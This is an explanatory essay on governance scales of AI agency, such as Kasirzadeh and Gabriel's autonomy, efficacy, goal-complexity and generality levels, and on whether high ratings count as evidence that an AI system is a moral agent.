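# Using governance scales of AI agency as evidence of moral agency

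## Background: governance scales and moral agency

Recent work on AI policy has produced governance scales of AI agency. Each is a set of graded dimensions, such as autonomy or generality, on which researchers rate AI systems so that regulators and developers can match oversight to risk. In ethics, a moral agent is a being whose acts can be morally right or wrong and who, on most accounts, is responsible for them. Both ideas use the word "agency", and some people read a high rating as a sign that the system is at least partly a moral agent. Whether a rating is evidence of moral agency matters for deciding who is to blame when an AI system does harm.

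### What an AI agent is

Most of the systems called AI agents in 2026 are built around a large language model, a statistical model trained on vast amounts of text that generates text in response to a request. On its own, such a model only produces text. Romain Darous, an engineer at the French data protection authority, explains in *Agentic AI* (2026) how tools and memory extend it. The model breaks the user's request into steps, and for each step it can call a tool such as a web browser, a calendar or an email program. The model uses the result to generate the next step, and the loop continues until the task is finished or a step needs the user's approval. A memory carries information from one session to the next. The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, calls a model with tools and memory attached "scaffolded", and its report on agentic AI notes that the same model can be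 more or less agentic depending on the scaffold.

In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton imagine asking an AI agent to buy a cinema ticket for a given evening. Without further prompting, it might look up what is showing in town, check the reviews, consider which films its user has liked before, and pay. An ordinary chatbot could only suggest how to do these things.

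There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Darous mentions a February 2026 OECD report that lists around ten definitions, and older uses of the term included robot vacuum cleaners and computer-controlled characters in video games. The description that matters most for the scales is in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by the philosophers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025). It describes AI agents as systems that can perform increasingly complex and consequential goal-directed actions in several domains with limited outside control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 AI agent products, including ChatGPT Agent, the coding tool Claude Code, the web browser Perplexity Comet, and Microsoft Copilot Studio, which companies use to build agents for office work.

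### Why researchers grade agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) treat agency as a matter of degree in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They avoid the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent because, they argue, too many disciplines define agency differently and disputes over definitions get in the way of anticipating harm. Instead, they list characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency. They give the example of a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, chooses the papers, reads them and writes the review. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and it finds and compiles the papers itself. The person no longer has to choose which papers are relevant, and may no longer be able to.

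An overseer needs to know how large that loss of control is, and simply classifying a system as an agent would hide this. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. They argue that without gradations, regulators risk holding very different systems to the same standard, which burdens harmless systems and leaves dangerous ones with too little supervision. Their model comes from car regulation. The Society of Automotive Engineers sorts vehicles into six levels of driving automation, from cars that a human drives entirely to cars that need no driver anywhere, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted those levels to AI agents in general.

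Grading also handles very simple systems better. Chai and Railton point out that a motion-sensitive light switch responds to its surroundings, yet hardly anyone would credit it with much agency. A sponge larva, which has only the precursor of a nervous system, swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner learns the layout of a room and starts up when dust collects. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents, provided one keeps their limits in view, since both use outside input and internal resources to get something done. A grain of sand that drifts along the same path as the larva doesn't use input or resources in this way.

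Even when agency is graded, anyone compiling a list of agents must decide which systems qualify. Staufer and colleagues admitted a product to their index only if it reached a minimum on each of several dimensions; for autonomy, it had to handle most of a task independently. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, likewise sets three entry conditions (a measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour, and some lasting record of the environment's state) and grades only the systems that meet them. Grading has become common enough that a regulator, the ICO, names autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality and underspecification as measures on which researchers have begun to evaluate agentic AI.

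### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

Suppose a vase lies broken on the floor. A storm may have blown the window open and knocked the vase over. A dog may have hit the table while chasing a ball, or an infant may have pulled at the tablecloth. Or a healthy adult guest may have thrown the vase at the wall in anger.

In each case something caused the breakage, and in that thin sense the storm is as "responsible" as the guest. But the storm had no goal. The dog wanted the ball and the infant wanted the cloth, or at least both behaved in ways that make sense only as directed at those things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. Philosophers have usually explained action through intention, though some hold that beings incapable of intentional action can also be agents. On most views, the dog and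 the infant are agents in this general sense and the storm is not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes the common view that normal adults may have the powers moral responsibility requires, while animals and very young children lack them. Theories of responsibility differ on what those powers are. To hold someone responsible is, roughly, to respond to them in ways that fit the judgment that they are responsible, often with praise or blame. We can blame an adult who does something wrong, demand an apology and expect a reason or excuse. We can also scold a dog, but only to train it. An earlier edition of *Moral Responsibility* notes that the powers needed for moral responsibility differ from the power to cause things, so we can't infer that something has them from the fact that it causes things. Young children, for example, cause many outcomes for which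 it would be wrong to blame them.

Being a moral agent is also different from being responsible for a particular act. If another guest had shoved the adult into the table, the adult would still be a moral agent but would not be to blame for the vase. Moral agency is the standing capacity that makes it sensible to ask whether someone is to blame. A rating on a governance scale describes what a system can do in general, so if it is relevant to either, it is relevant to moral agency. Blame for a particular accident also depends on the facts of that accident.

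A moral patient is a being whom others can wrong. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Vincent Müller draws the usual contrast that agents have responsibilities and patients have rights. Simple animals that feel pain but cannot make justified choices are patients but not agents. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, and shaking an infant wrongs the infant, although neither can do wrong. An adult is both agent and patient, and a storm is neither. Müller adds that philosophers normally assume every moral agent is also a moral patient. Anyone who concluded that an AI system was a moral agent would therefore have some reason to grant it rights, even though the governance scales do not measure whether a system can be harmed.

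### From a high score to moral agency

The inference that connects the scales to this older vocabulary takes three lines:

1. This system scores high on the scale.
2. The scale measures agency.
3. So the system is, to that degree, a moral agent.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo driverless car at level four, on scales from zero to five, for autonomy, goal complexity and efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter). If a high score on each scale is evidence of moral agency, the car is most of the way to being a moral agent on three counts. Many people will find that hard to believe. But their disbelief doesn't show where the inference from scores to moral agency goes wrong, and a future system with the same scores might be a more plausible candidate than a car.

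The most likely fault in the argument is that "agency" changes meaning between the premises and the conclusion. On the scale, it means something like the capacity to pursue goals and affect the world without close direction. The conclusion needs the kind of agency that makes someone answerable for what they do. The argument works only if the word keeps one sense throughout, and the meaning of "agent" shifts unusually easily. Bent traces the word through chemistry, where an agent is a substance that causes or takes part in a reaction, and through biology and economics. Nobody thinks a cleaning agent deserves praise for removing a stain. The shift from an AI agent to a moral agent is harder to notice because AI agents plan, use language and do work that people do.

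Several of the researchers who built the scales saw that they might be taken as evidence of moral agency and tried to prevent this. Chan and colleagues write that their paper is "**not** about the moral agency or consciousness of algorithms or machines", and that calling a system agentic does not shift moral responsibility from humans to the system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require an AI agent to have mental states like those of humans. Staufer and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop, and say they are not attributing human-like intentionality, consciousness or agency to the systems. Bent avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical weight and writes "agenticness" instead.

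These statements establish what the researchers meant by their terms, but not what the scores are evidence of. A scale made for matching oversight to risk might still track capacities that moral agency requires, just as a tailor's tape measure, made for fitting clothes, can provide evidence of whether a customer is a child or an adult. That would need separate evidence, because the shared word "agency" is not enough to establish it. Saying "to that degree" also assumes that moral agency comes in degrees and that those degrees line up with the levels on the scale. A governance researcher can grade autonomy from zero to five without taking a view on whether someone can be partly answerable for an action.

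The inference remains appealing, largely for practical reasons. The scales already exist, they allow for partial cases, and one can apply them without first settling what consciousness is. Müller notes that philosophers typically connect being a responsible person with free will and with phenomenal consciousness, the felt, first-person side of experience. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have such experience, but they admit that very little is understood about it or its physical basis. Settling that question before judging a system might take a very long time. Documenting a system's autonomy looks much more tractable. Staufer and colleagues annotated 45 fields of information, including levels of autonomy, for each of their 30 products from public documents, without running experiments.

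Treating a machine as a moral agent would also fill a gap in responsibility. Darous observes that when agents act across many services, it becomes harder to work out which party is responsible for what. Müller describes a similar worry that neither the human nor the machine may be responsible for killings by autonomous weapons, though he doubts that every event must have someone responsible for it. If a score could certify the machine as answerable, the machine could be blamed. Chan and colleagues resist this move, citing a survey about fictional AI robots in which respondents mostly did not regard the robots as moral agents and held the developers responsible. Not everyone, then, infers moral agency from such scores, but writers on governance do come close. *Decentralized Governance of Autonomous AI Agents* (2024), for example, offers autonomy, decision-making complexity, adaptability and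 potential impact as "practical proxies" for an agent's rationality, ethical grounding and goal alignment.

To judge whether high scores on governance scales are evidence of moral agency, one must first establish what a score records and state precisely what claim about moral agency it is supposed to support, since a vague claim is compatible with almost any evidence. One can then compare each dimension of the scales with the capacities that moral agency requires, and identify which required capacities the scales omit and why. The scales should also be tested on cases where people already agree, such as adults and infants, to see whether the ratings classify them correctly. Only then can one weigh how much a high score should influence someone who is unsure whether a system is a moral agent.

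## Reading what a governance scale records

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put a Waymo car at level four for autonomy because they judged that what they knew about the car matched a one-sentence definition of that level. Raters assign most scores on governance scales this way. To know what a score records, one has to read the definition behind it and the rater's reasons for applying it.

### Four characteristics without numbers

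Chan and colleagues give no scores at all. They list four characteristics, and hold that a system has more agency the more of them it has, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal that its operators or designers give it without being told how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between.
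- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions far ahead.

The list draws partly on principal-agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. Suppose a homeowner, the principal, hires an estate agent to sell a house. The estate agent deals with buyers directly on the owner's behalf, may have to plan months ahead, and doesn't get a script for each phone call. In Chan and colleagues' version, humans are the principal and the AI system is the agent.

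Their literature review example shows that the characteristics can increase unevenly. The program that needs only a topic is much more underspecified than the search engine. It probably plans more too, since what it opens next depends on what it has just found. But its impact is hardly more direct, because it delivers a document and a person still decides what to do with it. Chan and colleagues would call this program more agentic, but they give no rule for weighing one characteristic against another. If a second program planned less and acted more directly, we could not tell from their list which of the two had more agency.

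Because the definition of goal-directedness includes the words "as if", a rater needs to check only whether the system's behaviour fits an objective, without establishing that the system wants anything.

Chan and colleagues deliberately left autonomy off the list, though later scales put it first. They think the word covers things that should be kept separate. For example, many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they work only within the factory and affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues call these robots autonomous but deny that they have agency.

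### An entry test for AI agents

In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used the four characteristics to decide which systems to include in a public database of AI agents. They listed 67 systems as of the end of 2024. In practice, a system had to have meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could already hold open-ended conversations and search the web.

Each of the 67 systems has a card with 33 fields of information, such as the model it runs on, the tools it can use and any safety testing. No field records the amount of underspecification or planning. The four characteristics determined which systems were included, but the database doesn't record how far above the cut-off each one was.

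The later edition, by Staufer and colleagues, covers fewer products in more depth and replaces the entry test. A product must now meet four criteria: autonomy, goal complexity, interaction with its environment, and generality. Some of these have concrete checks. For goal complexity, the product must reliably make at least three tool calls by itself, from a high-level request without step-by-step instructions. For interaction with its environment, it must be able to choose its tools and have write access to a computer, which lets it change things as well as look at them.

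Staufer and colleagues also recorded autonomy in levels, using Feng and colleagues' scale, which runs from L1 to L5. The levels describe the user's role, from operator (L1), who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer (L5), who watches. According to the AI Agent Index website, chat agents are at L1 to L3 and web-browsing agents at L4 to L5. Agents built for companies are at L1 to L2 during design and L3 to L5 once running.

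Very few products had a single level. In one chat product, an ordinary conversation may be L1, while a "deep research" request, in which the system spends a long time searching and compiling information, runs at L3 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which companies set up to handle routine office work, are L1–L3 during design and L5 when a database change triggers them automatically. In these cases the level describes a way of using the product, so anyone who quotes a single level for the product is describing only one of its uses.

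The two editions also differ on at least one product. Casper and colleagues left out IBM's watsonx because it was not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, but Staufer and colleagues include an IBM watsonx product. A list of qualifying products can't show whether it was included because IBM added features or because the criteria changed.

### Six levels on each dimension

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel built the most detailed of these scales. They collected seven computer science definitions of an AI agent, published between 1995 and 2024, and looked for common features. Franklin and Graesser, for example, define an agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and Wooldridge defines one as a computer system capable of autonomous action to meet its design objectives. From the seven definitions, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew four properties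 that they consider constitutive of AI agency: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

Some of the definitions fit the four properties only loosely. Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook (1995) defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. This definition doesn't mention goals, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite its phrase about acting on the environment as evidence that every definition includes goal-directed behaviour. They acknowledge that generality is not explicit in all seven definitions, but include it because researchers have long been interested in the generality of AI systems and because breadth matters for forecasting a system's impact.

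Three of the four properties are graded on six levels. In the table below, the principal is the person or group the system acts for.

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Pursues no goal, so is not an agent | Cannot do a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task and cannot transfer the skill even to similar ones |
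| 2 | Does a range of automated tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex series of actions | Masters a family of related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone; needs the principal for critical decisions | Splits a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
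| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the others | Splits a goal into many subgoals that it has to balance and put in order | Works in most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Does all of this, generates its own goals without limit and interprets underspecified objectives | Does every cognitive task that humans do |

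The autonomy scale measures different things at different levels. A system moves from A.1 to A.2 by doing more kinds of task, and from A.3 to A.4 by needing a human less often. Both matter to the overseer, for whom the scale is designed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that an A.1 system may need only periodic review, while an A.4 system may need continuous monitoring and a way for a human to override it.

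Goal complexity is harder to measure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a goal to a maze, which gets harder as the route gets longer and each junction offers more choices. The possible measures they mention include the length of the plan the task requires, compared with what a person would need, and Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest possible description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it. These two measures can give very different results. Winning a game of Go is a simple goal by description length, because it takes only a few lines to write down, but a very complex one as a maze, because the game has more possible variations than there are atoms in the universe. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't commit to any measure, so a goal-complexity level currently depends on how a rater interprets phrases like "fairly direct".

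### How efficacy gets its level

Efficacy combines two judgements. The rater first decides how much the system can change its environment. At the lowest level, the system can only observe. A system with constrained impact has few possible actions, or its actions have small, local and temporary effects. One with intermediate impact can make substantial and lasting changes, and one with comprehensive impact has nearly full control of the environment.

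The rater then decides what kind of environment it is. A simulated environment is a closed space that someone can often reset, such as a game. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people, who have to interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, it handles tangible objects without human help. The matrix turns the two answers into a level:

| Degree of impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
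|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

Except in the bottom row, each entry can be calculated by adding a number for impact (1 for constrained, 2 for intermediate, 3 for comprehensive) to a number for the environment (0, 1 or 2, from left to right). One step up in impact therefore counts as much as one step towards the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not argue for this equal weighting, and they say the relative weights may need adjusting for particular uses.

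Because the levels come from adding, E.3 appears three times. A system with full control of a simulation gets E.3, and so does one that can only nudge real objects. Someone who sees only the level can't tell which kind of system it is, although the difference would matter a great deal to anyone standing next to it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention empowerment as a measure of the degree of impact. Empowerment is roughly how far an agent's actions can influence what it will later sense, and they express it as a number η between 0 and 1. An η of about zero corresponds to observation only, values below 0.33 to constrained impact, values from 0.33 up to 0.67 to intermediate impact, and higher values to comprehensive impact. A measured η would make the ratings much easier to check, but none of the four published profiles includes one.

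### The four published profiles

An agentic profile is the list of levels that one system receives on all the dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published four, with a paragraph of reasons for each:

| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
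| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, chooses its moves without oversight. People still have to start and end its games and deal with technical faults, so it is rated A.3. It can affect only the outcome of a game, so its impact is classed as constrained and its environment as simulated. Its only goal is to maximise its chance of winning, and it cannot do anything except play Go.

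ChatGPT-3.5 here means the chatbot without tools. People have to start each task and check the output. Its answers can change what people think and do, but it can't act online or in the physical world by itself. It gets a higher generality level than AlphaGo because it can translate, give advice and find information.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, could control a web browser and other tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raised its autonomy rating because it could carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision, and its goal complexity rating because it could coordinate several objectives. The Waymo car gets its high ratings because it drives through real traffic without a human driver while balancing safety, speed and comfort. Its generality is rated only G.2 because it does nothing but drive and navigate.

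Some of these ratings could easily have been different. AlphaGo has complete mastery of Go, and a rater who took the game as its environment might call its impact comprehensive and rate it E.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated it E.1 because it cannot alter the rules. The GC.3 rating for ChatGPT-3.5's goal complexity is more puzzling, since GC.3 is for systems that can split a complex goal into subgoals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain the rating by saying that ChatGPT-3.5 responds sensibly to complicated requests, but add that it lacks the reasoning needed to split up sufficiently complex requests. That description seems to fit GC.2 at least as well.

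They do not report having a second group of raters assign levels independently. Staufer and colleagues did have a second annotator review every entry in their index, and resolved 37 discrepancies among its 1,350 fields by discussion. That rate of disagreement is low, but most of the fields hold plain facts, such as a release date, which leave less room for judgement than a level does.

### Where the matrix fits software badly

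Some AI agents act on live digital systems without human help. An agent might transfer money, delete a company's code or send a thousand emails, typically through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send commands to another. No human intervenes between the command and its effect, so the environment isn't mediated as the matrix defines it. The environment isn't physical either, because the agent touches no tangible object. And nobody can reset the recipient's bank account the way they could reset a game.

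The matrix has no column for this. As a result, the financial adviser program that executes trades worth millions of dollars has no obvious cell, even though it was one of the examples that motivated the efficacy dimension.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet E.3 because it acted mainly in a mediated environment but could also affect the world more directly, for example through API calls. They seem to have used the nearest available column and raised the level to account for the direct actions. That is reasonable, but another rater could put the same facts in a different cell.

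One could repair the matrix by going back to the considerations that separate the environments, which are whether changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them, and how they affect other people. A completed payment to a fraudster persists, is hard to reverse, and harms someone. By these considerations, much of the live internet belongs near the physical column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale or reversibility could be added to it.

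### Rating a newer product

A worked example shows how much discretion a rating involves. ChatGPT Agent is OpenAI's chat product that can operate websites for its user. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not profile it, and Staufer and colleagues rate only its autonomy, so the levels below are unofficial. They apply the published definitions to the product as Staufer and colleagues documented it at the end of 2025, and they are only as credible as the reasons given for them.

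The agent rates A.3 for autonomy, the level at which a system does most tasks alone and relies on its principal for critical decisions. It works through websites by itself but needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. It may need no input at all for a request with no sensitive step, such as comparing the opening hours of ten museums, and a rater who looked only at such requests could defend A.4. Staufer and colleagues rate it L2 to L4 on the scale by Feng and colleagues.

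The agent's *efficacy* is E.3, with low confidence. It runs on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, and its command terminal has limited network access, but its browser can reach real websites and change things there. Following the precedent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this is intermediate impact in a mostly mediated environment, which gives E.3. Treating live websites as equivalent to the physical world would raise the rating to E.4. If the approval steps and restricted terminal leave the agent with only constrained impact, the rating drops to E.2 in the mediated column.

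The goal complexity rating is GC.4. Every product in the index must be able to break high-level objectives into subgoals, which guarantees at least GC.3. GC.4 requires balancing and ordering many subgoals, and the evidence for that is mostly that Claude 3.5 Sonnet received GC.4 for similar abilities. GC.5 also requires a system to interpret underspecified objectives, which every product in the index must already do to some extent, and to generate its own goals without limit. Nothing in the documentation shows the second ability.

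The agent rates G.3 for generality. The index includes only products that can do general-purpose tasks, so the agent clearly works in several domains. G.4 would require it to succeed in most domains of human cognitive work, and an index compiled from public documents can't establish that it does.

The result is A.3/E.3/GC.4/G.3, the same profile that Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools already had. The two products may be alike in the respects that the ladders record. But the levels are also so wide that a system could improve a lot without leaving its level. For example, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at G.3, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet can operate a computer and ChatGPT-3.5 can only write text.

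A small change in a product's settings can change its level. Perplexity's browser Comet is at L4 to L5, higher than ChatGPT Agent, because it carries on without approval steps once a user has started it. OpenAI could raise ChatGPT Agent's autonomy level by removing the checkout approval, without altering the underlying model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect such changes. They call profiles dynamic and recommend reassessing agents regularly for each deployment. A complete profile therefore includes the date and the product's configuration.

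### Levels as ranks

The levels are ordinal, meaning they rank systems without measuring how far apart they are, just as the runner who comes second in a race may be a tenth of a second or ten minutes behind the winner. A.4 is more autonomy than A.3, but the definitions don't make the step from A.3 to A.4 equal to the step from A.1 to A.2. Placing a Waymo car at level four out of five therefore does not mean it has 80 per cent of full autonomy.

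Adding the levels up is no better, because the totals depend on how the levels are numbered. The Waymo car's levels sum to 14 and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13, which would rank the car slightly higher in agency. If someone renumbered the generality ladder 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, because the jump from one domain to several seemed especially large, the order and definitions of the levels would stay the same. But Claude's total would rise to 15 while the car's stayed at 14, so the ranking would reverse without any change in either system.

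Pictures of the profiles can also mislead, because readers naturally take a larger figure to mean more agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw each profile as a four-sided figure on four axes. For ChatGPT-3.5, swapping the efficacy and goal-complexity axes changes the figure's area, even though the system's ratings stay the same.

One can still say that one system ranks above another on a single ladder, or that it ranks at least as high on all four, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet does compared with ChatGPT-3.5. But if one system is ahead on autonomy and the other on generality, the levels alone do not show which has more agency.

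Level numbers also do not carry over from one scale to another. Staufer and colleagues, for example, treat A.3 as corresponding to L2 on the scale by Feng and colleagues. So "this agent has level-three autonomy" means different things depending on which scale the speaker has in mind.

The efficacy matrix has this problem because its rule adds a rank for impact to a rank for environment. The total is convenient for sorting systems into groups for oversight, but the difference between E.2 and E.4 is not a measured quantity.

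### Other ways of dividing agency

OpenAI published a different set of dimensions in 2023. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues define "agenticness" by how well a system can adapt to complex surroundings and reach complex goals in them with little human supervision. They divide it into four components and illustrate each by comparing a more agentic case with a less agentic one.

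Goal complexity covers how hard the system's goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that answers analytical questions about law and programming has more goal complexity than one that only sorts texts into those two subjects. Environmental complexity includes how many domains, parties and tools are involved and how long the work lasts. A system that is expert at every board game has more of it than one that is expert only at chess. Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff do this better than a program following fixed rules. Independent execution is how reliably the system reaches its goals with little human intervention. A car that can drive itself in some conditions has more of it than an ordinary car.

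Shavit and colleagues' scale has no numbered levels, and it divides properties differently from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. Shavit and colleagues count the range of goals as part of goal complexity, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would mostly count it as generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also include generality among the four properties that make up agency, whereas Shavit and colleagues treat the generality of a system's capabilities as conceptually distinct from agenticness. They do think more general capabilities can make it possible for a system to act as an agent.

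The two scales differ most in how they treat the physical world. Shavit and colleagues write that agenticness is not tied to physicality and that many digital systems are more agentic than most robots. They accept that physical consequences can increase the risks, but they don't count those consequences as additional agency. In the efficacy matrix, moving from simulated to physical surroundings raises a system's level by two steps, even if its degree of impact stays the same. A coding assistant could therefore rank above a robot arm on one scale and below it on the other.

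Governments have started using similar ideas. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents. The guidance appeared to be the only formal framework written specifically for agentic AI when Raji and Bashir surveyed the field in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026). IMDA added best practices and case studies in May, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

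IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes two properties of an agent, action-space and autonomy. This distinction is the part of the framework that resembles a governance scale. The framework's four "dimensions" are jobs for the organisation, such as assessing risks and putting technical controls in place. Action-space is the range of things an agent has permission to do. It depends on whether the agent can reach only a sealed-off test area, the organisation's own systems, or outside services as well, and on whether it can change information there or only read it. An agent that makes payments through an outside service fits clearly into this classification but not into the efficacy matrix.

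IMDA treats autonomy as depending partly on the agent's instructions. An agent that has to follow a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgement. Autonomy also depends on how closely people are involved, and IMDA describes four arrangements. The agent may propose steps that a human carries out, work alongside a human who approves significant steps, need approval only at critical points or after failures, or run while a human observes. These arrangements closely follow the user roles in the ladder by Feng and colleagues, but IMDA doesn't number them or combine them with action-space into a score.

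An organisation can change its agent's action-space and autonomy without changing the model. Revoking write access reduces the action-space, and adding an approval step reduces autonomy. Whichever settings the organisation chooses, the Singapore government holds that humans are "ultimately accountable", according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by its digital ministry, MDDI.

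## Stating what the scores would have to show

Two people can agree on every rating a system has received and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent, because they mean different things by the term. *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy (Semler, 2025), lists eight meanings, including a being that people expect to meet moral standards, one that others can praise or blame, one that acts competently in moral matters, and one that governs itself. A being can fit some of these descriptions without fitting others. Anyone who offers a score as evidence of moral agency therefore has to say which meaning they intend. Four accounts of moral agency differ widely on what the scores would have to show.

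### Accounts that require a mind

*A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) calls it the standard view that a moral agent must have a mind. In the version it cites from the philosopher Deborah Johnson, a moral agent causes an event with its body, and the direct cause is its own beliefs, desires and similar internal states, which together give it a reason to act. The guest who throws the vase in anger meets this condition, unlike a storm. Johnson thinks computers also fail to meet it, however much their behaviour resembles action. She argues that a computer's designers supply any purposes it seems to have.

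Many supporters of this view also require phenomenal consciousness, and Behdadi and Munthe find two main arguments for this. One is that an agent needs feelings such as compassion to make competent moral judgments about a situation. The other is that praise and blame work partly through pride, shame and remorse. If the guest could feel none of these, demanding an apology would lose much of its meaning.

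In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Kenneth Himma ties moral agency to being accountable for one's behaviour. The usual requirements are that the agent chooses its acts freely and knows right from wrong. According to Semler, Himma holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. But Behdadi and Munthe note that Himma thinks a machine could be conscious if it were sophisticated and humanlike enough.

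Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies". A zombie here is an imaginary being that functions exactly as a human does but feels nothing. According to Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), her argument is mainly about motivation. When we consider doing something, we imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this moves us to do it or to hold back. A being with no sense of pain can't be moved by a reason not to inflict it. Véliz thinks a moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are, but needn't have felt every kind of pain.

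In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) reaches a similar verdict on large language models without explicitly requiring phenomenal consciousness. He argues that only an agent that can commit itself to its actions can be responsible for them. A man who deceives a friend has committed himself to a course of action, which he can later defend or regret, but a man who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment.

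Keshet holds that commitment requires an agent to regard its actions as its own. It also requires intrinsic intentionality, which means that the agent's states are about something for the agent itself. If I think there is a dog in the yard and the yard is empty, I am mistaken. If a thermometer shows 22°C in a freezing room, it is faulty but not mistaken, because its reading is about temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect. A model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a sampling procedure picks one. The pick may vary between runs, but random variation doesn't make it a decision. The same model may produce an argument that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, and Keshet thinks it has no capacity to reconcile the two or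 to treat either as binding.

Some of Keshet's reasoning about how models work is hasty. He writes that sampling plays no part in training, which is true of the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates whole answers by sampling and training makes the answers that score well more likely. Keshet could reply that the scores still come from outside the model.

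Keshet's answer to functionalism is also incomplete. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role inside a system, so anything organised in the right way has it. Keshet objects that matching a human's inputs and outputs would not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also care about the organisation between the inputs and the outputs, and on that point he mostly repeats his requirement. His argument will persuade people who already accept that a system's internal organisation could never be enough for a mental state.

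### Four capacities without consciousness

Semler asks us to imagine that we are helping a team of engineers to build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give it any sophisticated capacity we like, except consciousness. Semler argues that the robot could still be a moral agent, because it could have the four capacities that matter most:

- Action means doing something because of one's beliefs, desires or intentions. A ceiling fan only behaves.
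- Possession of moral concepts means being able to apply ideas such as wrongness accurately and in sophisticated ways. This plausibly includes telling moral rules apart from mere conventions.
- Responsiveness to moral reasons is the capacity to recognise moral considerations and adjust one's action to them.
- Moral understanding is a grasp of why an act is right or wrong and of how different moral reasons are connected.

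Semler divides responsiveness into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can walk home by a quick route on which he would injure a bystander, or by a slower one on which nobody gets hurt. To be responsive, he has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it as a reason against the quick route, and be able to change his route because of it, so that he would have chosen differently if the facts had been different. Someone could have the second ability without the first. For example, a person who knows that causing pain is wrong might be bad at reading faces and fail to notice that anyone is in pain.

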